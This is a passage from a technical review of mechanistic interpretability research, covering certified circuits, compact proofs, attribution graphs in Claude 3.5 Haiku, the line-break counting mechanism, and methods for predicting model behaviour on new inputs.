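Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They distinguish instability, which more data can reduce, from the deeper problem that several circuits may fit even unlimited data equally well. A later section covers which claims evidence can certify, however much there is.

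### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use resampling to choose the circuit as well as to check it. They delete each example with a fixed probability *p*, run any search method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%, and is rejected if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out.

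The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose somebody adds one example to the dataset. A run deletes that example with probability *p*, and then the addition makes no difference, so at most a share 1 − *p* of the runs can change. After *r* edits, at least a share *p*^*r* of the runs is unaffected. A component that started above τ therefore keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*^*r*) is at least one half, which gives

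*r* ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln *p*

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 1. One edit can reduce a component's share from 95% to 55% at worst, but two could reduce it to 31%. Anani and colleagues prove that the majority stays the same, which is slightly weaker than their claim that the circuit provably stays the same. A component at 55% would miss the 95% threshold, so repeating the procedure could leave it undecided.

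In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits kept perfect accuracy on new prompts with 12.9% of the connections instead of 30% for IOI, and 1% instead of 4% for greater-than. The guarantee for greater-than covers up to 50 edits to a dataset of only 100 prompts, but it requires deleting each prompt with 99% probability. A run therefore keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of runs would keep none. The guarantee then mostly concerns components that the search would select from almost any single prompt.

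The results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, need more caution. The certified circuits had 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 83% for standard circuits and 78% for the full network. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certification captures the concept better. But each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. A fairer test would include pictures of other classes. The certified circuits were also not faithful to the network on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, since they classified 94% of them correctly and the network only 7%.

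Stability also doesn't protect against a systematic mistake. If zeroing makes an irrelevant neuron look important on every prompt, as in Yavuz's experiment, that neuron will be selected on every resampled dataset. Hadad and colleagues provide a different kind of guarantee, which keeps the circuit fixed and covers small changes to the input. According to Anani and colleagues, these guarantees are limited to small image models.

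### Random networks and the dead salmon

Researchers can catch systematic mistakes by running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. The best-known precedent comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. When they tested thousands of small regions separately, a few appeared to respond, but none did after they corrected for the number of tests.

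*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and different co-authors, argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and got features that scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond to a recognisable kind of text even though the network has learned nothing.

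The control has to include the search, because a flexible search creates the false result. For example, the best score that distributed alignment search reached in a random network was 0.69, and the two rejected models of Alpaca scored barely higher, at 0.70 and 0.72.

Random networks are a poor control for circuit scores, however. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator measures the full network's behaviour, and in a random network that measure is close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless. For these scores, it is better to keep the trained network and scramble the labels or the high-level model's predictions, as Eftekharizadeh did. Correcting for the number of tests would not have been enough in either example, because a random network's apparent mechanism persists no matter how much data is added. The control provides a baseline that the real result has to beat.

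### Proving accuracy over all inputs

A proof can show that failures never happen, whereas sampling can only show that they are rare. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this soon becomes impossible for longer inputs. The researchers instead used a mechanistic model to cover many inputs with one calculation.

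These transformers have one layer with one attention head. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified version of the proof, with invented figures, shows how to use this. The attention weights depend on a score for each number. Suppose the largest number's score is at least 2 higher than each of the others. Its attention weight is then at least

1 / (1 + 3*e*⁻²) ≈ 0.71

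Suppose also that copying the largest number puts its logit at least 10 ahead of any other answer, and that copying another number can reduce that lead by at most 20. The lead is then at least 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 20 = 1.3, which is above zero, so the network's answer must be correct. If the condition on scores holds whenever the largest number is 40 and the others are 38 or less, this one calculation covers 237,276 inputs.

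Now suppose the score is only 0.5 higher. The guaranteed attention weight is then 0.35, which is too low for the calculation to guarantee a positive lead. The network may still be right on these inputs, but the proof has to count them as wrong. The proof therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy, which can be far below the true accuracy. A mistaken mechanistic model can weaken this bound but cannot make it false.

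A proof of a lower bound on a network's accuracy gives two measures of understanding. One is the proof's length, or how much computation it takes to check, and the other is how close the bound is to the true accuracy. Both are necessary, because running every input gives a perfectly tight bound with no understanding, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training seeds. Shorter proofs left fewer parts of the network unexplained, but usually gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the network gave tighter bounds.

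The main obstacle was noise. Real weights match the description only approximately, and a proof must cover the case where all the small deviations combine in the worst possible way. In practice the deviations mostly cancel out, but proving this can take almost as long as running the network on every input. A good description of a noisy network can therefore yield a weak bound.

### The dispute over group multiplication

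Compact proofs have also helped to judge between rival explanations of how a network combines two reorderings of a set of objects into one. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs. The reorderings, together with the rule for combining them, form a group. Modular addition is a simpler example.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that small networks solve this task with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. The six reorderings of three objects correspond to the symmetries of a triangle, each of which can be written as a 2-by-2 matrix. To combine *a* and *b*, the network would multiply their matrices, multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate answer *c*, and add up the diagonal. The total is 2 if *c* is correct,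 because the product then leaves the triangle as it was, and 0 or −1 otherwise. The Clock algorithm is a special case, because the diagonal of a rotation matrix adds up to twice the cosine of the angle.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks and found no good evidence of matrix multiplication. They proposed that neurons sort the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. Here, *ab* means applying *b* first and then *a*. Whether *ab* moves object 1 to place 3 depends only on where *b* moves object 1 and which place *a* moves to place 3. A neuron can compare these two places by addition. It gives every place its own number, then adds the number for the place *a* moves to place 3 and the negative of the number for the place where *b* puts object 1. The sum is zero exactly when the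 two places match.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A function that depends only on cosets is also simple to write in terms of representations, so finding representations in the weights cannot show which account is correct. The two accounts differ in how the network combines its two inputs, as do the Clock and the Pizza.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) turned both earlier explanations into proofs about accuracy, but neither gave a useful lower bound. They then found additional structure in the weights that partly reconciles the two. In the triangle example, the matrices act on the whole plane but always move corners to corners. These few corner vectors come from the representation, and a network can use them to track where each corner goes, which is the information in the cosets. For networks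 trained on five objects, a proof based on this structure ran about three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

This is good evidence that the new explanation includes something the earlier ones left out. It is weaker evidence that the earlier ones are wrong, because an incomplete explanation can also fail to give a bound, and a better proof might derive more from it. The new proof gave no such guarantee for the other 55% of networks. Some of these may use a different mechanism, and others may use the same one with too much noise.

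## Building and checking a mechanistic model of a large language model

The networks in the group-multiplication dispute are small enough for researchers to examine every weight. Nobody can do this for a commercial language model, and its neurons are hard to interpret individually because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic addressed both problems by replacing part of the network with components that are easier to interpret. They traced how these components produce the output for a single prompt, then tested the result in the original network. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

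### Replacing the MLPs with features

A transcoder is a second network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it therefore describes what the MLP computes, not only what the network represents at one point.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let *x*ₖ be the residual stream at layer *k*. The feature activations at that layer are

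*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ*x*ₖ)

and the predicted output of the layer's MLP is

*ŷ*ₖ = D₁ₖ*a*₁ + D₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + Dₖₖ*a*ₖ

E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the gap between *ŷ*ₖ and the real MLP output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
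| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reconstructing the MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement model is the original network with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is not good enough to stand in for the original, partly because errors in early layers disturb the later ones.

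### Drawing the graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original network, but the error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence for the mechanism.

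With these parts fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The invented numbers below show what might feed into a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

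| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3.0 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| An opposing feature | 1.0 × (−0.3) | −0.3 |
| Error terms | | 0.6 |

The contributions to the "Austin" feature add up to 3.5, so if its threshold is 2, it is active. Setting "Texas" to zero would leave 1.5, so the graph predicts that the feature would switch off.

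A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune it. The pruning method converts the absolute values of the contributions to each node into shares of their total. "Texas" supplies 2.0 out of 4.1 to the "Austin" feature, or 49%. If "Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the answer's logit, then "Texas" has an influence of 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.29 along this path, and its total influence is the sum over all paths. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 arrows.

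The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role on this prompt. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method good enough. Grouping by hand is subjective, so it matters that Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

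### Testing the graph in the original network

The graph describes the corrected replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers suppress or inject groups of features in the original and check the effects on other features and on the output.

In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. The best evidence came when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". One would not expect damage alone to produce California's capital. However, the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route isn't the only one.

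A graph can get the general structure right and still get details wrong. For "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found separate routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

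Several choices make these tests easier to pass:

- The method holds MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, a feature's direct effect on another has to match the graph, so only later effects are a real test. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.
- The researchers often try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect.
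- Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Features are never negative on ordinary inputs, which means that the intervention puts the network in an unnatural state.
- Most tests check only whether a whole group of features goes up or down.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same change in the original network and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the two networks diverged considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore reasonably reliable for effects in nearby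 layers, but much less so for effects many layers away.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the figure is hard to quantify, and that their published examples are all successes. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. (A later section covers how circuit tracing did in a controlled prediction contest.)

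### What the graph leaves out

The most serious omission is how the network computes its attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because it comes after "Aunt". The graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the correct option, (B), but doesn't explain how the model determined that 1945 was right. The usual interventions can't fill this gap, because they fix the attention weights too. The method would probably also miss the most interesting part of the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to.

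Error terms are the other main gap. They have no inputs in the graph, so tracing backward from the answer stops when it reaches one. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer ("telephone") led back to words in the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. The problem is worse for unusual inputs. When the researchers asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This seriously limits the method's use for investigating attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

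The graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but features for a familiar person or fact suppress them, so an ordinary graph of a correct answer omits them. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Even a perfect reconstruction could use the wrong mechanism. With separate transcoders for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. A cross-layer transcoder compresses this chain into a few early features. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original network's mechanism if that network relies on the chain.

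Finally, feature labels are often too coarse or wrong. Addition is unusual because researchers can check each feature against every problem with numbers from 0 to 99. When they did, they found that they had mislabelled a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. The team also wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A graph for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how Claude handles another, even when the output is the same.

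### How Claude decides where to break a line

Many documents have a fixed maximum line width, and a language model has to predict the line breaks as well as the words. This is hard because the model receives tokens without information on how many characters each one has. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They removed the line breaks from a variety of prose texts and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

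In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The attribution graph suggested that features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the limit, and that these combine with features for the planned next word to predict a line break.

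The team had first tried to find the mechanism with only probes and patching, with little success. They had been training probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned from the graph which variables to look for. They still found the features confusing when they looked only at texts that activated them, and understood the features' roles only after testing them on the artificially wrapped texts.

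#### From features to a curve

Ten features track the number of characters so far in the line. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten features divide this curve into overlapping stretches, so the features and the curve describe the same representation. A probe based on a single straight scale also predicted the count very well (R² of 0.985), although the network does not store the count that way.

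The curve has a practical advantage over a straight scale, because the network can rotate it. A simplified version with a circle shows why this helps. Suppose that a count of *i* sits at an angle of 2*i* degrees, and a line width of *w* at 2*w* degrees. An attention head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees and compares the two, which gives

score = cos(2(*i* + 5 − *w*))

The score is highest when the character count *i* is 5 less than the line width *w*. With a width of 50, it is 1.00 at 45 characters, 0.87 at 30 and 0 at the start of the line. If the count and width were represented along a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the score would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit. The model's actual curve bends more sharply than a circle, so it separates neighbouring counts better.

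Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of what they call boundary heads, which attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The weights aligned each character count with a slightly larger line width, whereas those of a random head in the same layer did not. One boundary head can't precisely estimate how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there would be others with different offsets. Together, the heads give a precise estimate.

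The last step compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the model represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, a boundary in only three dimensions gave a true line break a higher score than another position 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

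In this account, five heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. Their combined estimate has an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97.

#### Interventions

The team removed the subspace that holds the character count and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. This is better evidence than a general rise in loss, because it links the subspace to one kind of prediction.

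They then changed the character count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. "Aluminum" fits on the line if the count is 40 or less, so a lower count should make the model write it. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered the model's decision. A similar swap worked for the number of characters remaining, which takes up only two dimensions.

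#### Inputs designed to mislead the mechanism

The most unusual evidence came from inputs that the team designed using their knowledge of the mechanism. They found that in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. "@@" is a delimiter in git diffs, which show changes to a file, so it makes sense to start counting from there in a diff. If these heads determine the count, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb it, even if the line's length stays the same.

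Inserting "@@" drew the heads' attention to those characters as well as to the line break, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. To test whether any odd insertion would do this, the team tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

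This result is stronger than the IOI test that repeated both names, because it is hard to see why anyone would have tried "@@" without first looking at the heads. Code symbols may instead make the text look like code, where the model has less reason to predict wrapped lines. The correlation with attention doesn't fully exclude this explanation, but a second experiment makes it less plausible. When the researchers asked the model to compare the lengths of two texts, "@@" distorted its answer too. But if the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model correctly chose the alternative as shorter. It therefore seems to count from the "@@", as the mechanism implies.

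The account is incomplete because Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles documents whose line width varies, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

### Repeating and automating the work

Independent researchers have to check the line-break study on other models, since Claude's weights are not public. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same kind of representation in publicly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and the much smaller Pythia-410M, in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. They also checked automatically generated descriptions of the position features against what the features do, and found that some descriptions were wrong.

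Researchers have also found two-step reasoning very similar to the Dallas example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to *ADAG* (2026). The paper notes that people had interpreted all these graphs by hand, so it automates the grouping and labelling and tests the result on questions about state capitals. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model instead writes four or five variations of the original prompt with different places or objects, which can help distinguish a feature for Dallas from one for cities in general. However, this method uses graphs that fix the attention weights, so better labels will not recover what those graphs leave out.

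Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, went further and had language models run the whole cycle of forming and testing hypotheses. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the right answers were available. The agent received a circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and then worked through each component in turn:

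1. Write and run code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. Propose what the component does.
3. Plan an intervention, stating which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it.
4. Run the intervention and decide. If the hypothesis fails, propose another one.

At the end, the agent assigned each component to one of five categories and described the component's role and the task of the whole circuit. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions. Only the lower grade counted, partly to limit the effect of a model favouring its own answers. These grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of ten tasks.

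| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same category and always choosing it would score 44%. The task scores are weak evidence of mechanistic understanding, since an agent might guess the task from the five examples. The quality of the component descriptions is the most relevant measure, and even the best agents scored only about 0.6 on it. The circuits were also small, averaging about two components, and the agents did not have to find them.

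The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations. Failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, code that did not run, or hypotheses that the agent never confirmed or rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans but had the most trouble running code. Newer models may well do better. A deeper concern is that the same model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test and judges the result, so a misunderstanding at the start can carry through to the end.

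Khan and colleagues also tried two of the agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so some of the agents' answers may have come from their training data. Khan and colleagues had left IOI out of their main test for this reason.

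## Predicting behaviour on new inputs and new networks

Most of the tests described so far change a network's internals and check the effect. The other main test leaves the internals unchanged and gives the network inputs that weren't used to build the mechanistic model, as in the experiment that put "@@" into wrapped text.

An intervention shows whether a component affects the output as the mechanistic model implies. It is usually run on inputs similar to those used to find the component, so it doesn't show whether the network still relies on that component when the inputs change. Predicting the output on a new input tests the mechanistic model against the whole network, including everything the model leaves out, so the prediction can fail because another mechanism determines the output. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence about causes than an intervention, as with the IOI sentences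 that repeated both names.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which new inputs are essential. In a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. The neuron could represent doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Because the two properties always occur together in the training data, distinguishing these explanations requires an input that separates them, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

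### Setting up the test

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the mechanistic model, including any thresholds and the way of measuring each component.
2. Write down the prediction and the result that would refute it.
3. Choose inputs on which rival explanations give different answers.
4. Score the prediction against a simple baseline that ignores the mechanism.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?*, a 2026 study of language models that use tools, shows how strict the first step can be. The researchers used development data to choose where and how strongly to intervene, and kept the test data sealed. Before the final run, they checked that the files, software and settings matched the plan, still without opening the test data. Six of the 3,652 examples needed too much memory to run, and the researchers recorded that none of the six came from the test set.

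*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) is a useful example of the second step. It registered its main predictions before running the experiments, added later ones as dated amendments, and labelled the analyses devised during revision. When it repeated the work on a second dataset, one result held only for the first. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) suggests also registering the number of tests, because a small pilot can show roughly how many a claim will need.

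Many studies score predictions with the AUC-ROC (AUC). If the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Failures predicted from a circuit

The most direct use of a circuit is to work out where it should fail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers trained on Python code. They forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest networks, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") networks with the same training loss.

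One circuit predicts "]" to close a list or "]]" to close a nested list. A detector responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all tokens so far. A second head predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using a detector value of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
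|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]", wrong |

Both failures occurred in the real network. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made it close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made it close only once. The long-list errors varied with the strength of the signal that carries the average. This is better evidence for the circuit than the errors alone, because a programmer who hadn't seen the circuit might well have tried long lists but would have had no reason to expect that relationship.

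Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse networks. This is only modest evidence that dense networks average brackets too, because long lists could cause errors for other reasons. The method is unlikely to work directly on leading models, because sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of comparable ability. The two bracket failures are also selected examples, reported without a count of the predictions that failed.

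Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that some of the sentences on which the IOI circuit and its network differ most follow a pattern, such as a romantic context, while others look random. A researcher could perhaps use the patterns to repair the circuit, but the random-looking sentences give little indication of what to change.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. If the usual explanation were right and the circuit discarded repeated names, it would do badly on these sentences. But it was almost always right, and it did so much better than the full network that its faithfulness was far above 1. So the circuit doesn't behave like the network on these sentences, and the usual explanation doesn't describe the circuit.

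### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used mechanistic models to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. High-level causal models were already available for two of them, IOI and the price-range task from the Alpaca study. Researchers know only part of the mechanism for the other three, which were recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

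Their reasoning is that a network that is reliably right must be using a systematic solution. If it stops using that solution on an unfamiliar input, its answer is probably wrong. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks this as follows:

1. On familiar inputs that the network answers correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries a variable of the high-level causal model.
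2. Run the network on the new input and record the activations in that subspace.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar inputs, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Count how often the network gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts after the swap.

For IOI, the variable is the position of the name to output. Suppose the network answers a new sentence with the first of its two names. If the subspace carries "first", copying its value into ten familiar sentences should make the network choose the first name in each. Nine successes would give a score of 0.9, while five would give 0.5 and suggest that the original answer came from something else. The score is averaged over several familiar sentences because the rest of any one sentence might bias the answer.

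Huang and colleagues infer the expected position either from the network's answer, as here, or from the new sentence itself. Someone who uses the sentence already knows the right answer, so the score then tests the mechanism but is of little use for warning of errors.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same subspace, again on familiar inputs with correct answers. The score for a new input is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If the classifier gives 0.98 to "first" and 0.02 to "second", the method predicts a correct answer, while 0.55 and 0.45 suggest that a wrong answer is more likely. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and hard to collect.

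The baselines were the model's confidence in its own output, and probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations chosen without regard to the mechanism. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer but reduced the model's accuracy. They scored the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows one change per task.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | AUC, best confidence score | AUC, best baseline probe | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
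|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC on eight of the ten changes and averaged 13.84% higher than earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the mechanism was best known. Value probing did well only occasionally, and its AUC for IOI with foreign names was 0.61.

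On familiar inputs, the simpler methods were often as good or better. For price ranges, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. But the probe's AUC fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs, but only a few still do on new ones. Those few tended to be the features that affect the output, which is good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps with prediction.

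AUC generally rose with IIA but levelled off as IIA approached 1, and some early-layer subspaces predicted correctness poorly despite a high IIA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network easily computes the variables encoded in these subspaces whether or not its final answer is right. They propose using AUC to choose between subspaces with similar IIA.

The study predicts only whether an answer is right, not what it will be. The prediction requires running the network on the new input and inspecting the activations, so it is closer to detecting errors during use than to forecasting behaviour in advance.

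### Predicting which rule a network follows

A harder task is to predict a network's behaviour on a new kind of input without running it on such inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from the left.

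| String | In the training data? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | True | True | True |
|)) | Yes | False | False | True |
| )))( | Yes | False | False | False |
|)( | No | True | False | True |
| )(() | No | True | False | False |

The last two strings distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule. They also expose a cruder rule, under which a string is true if it starts with an opening bracket.

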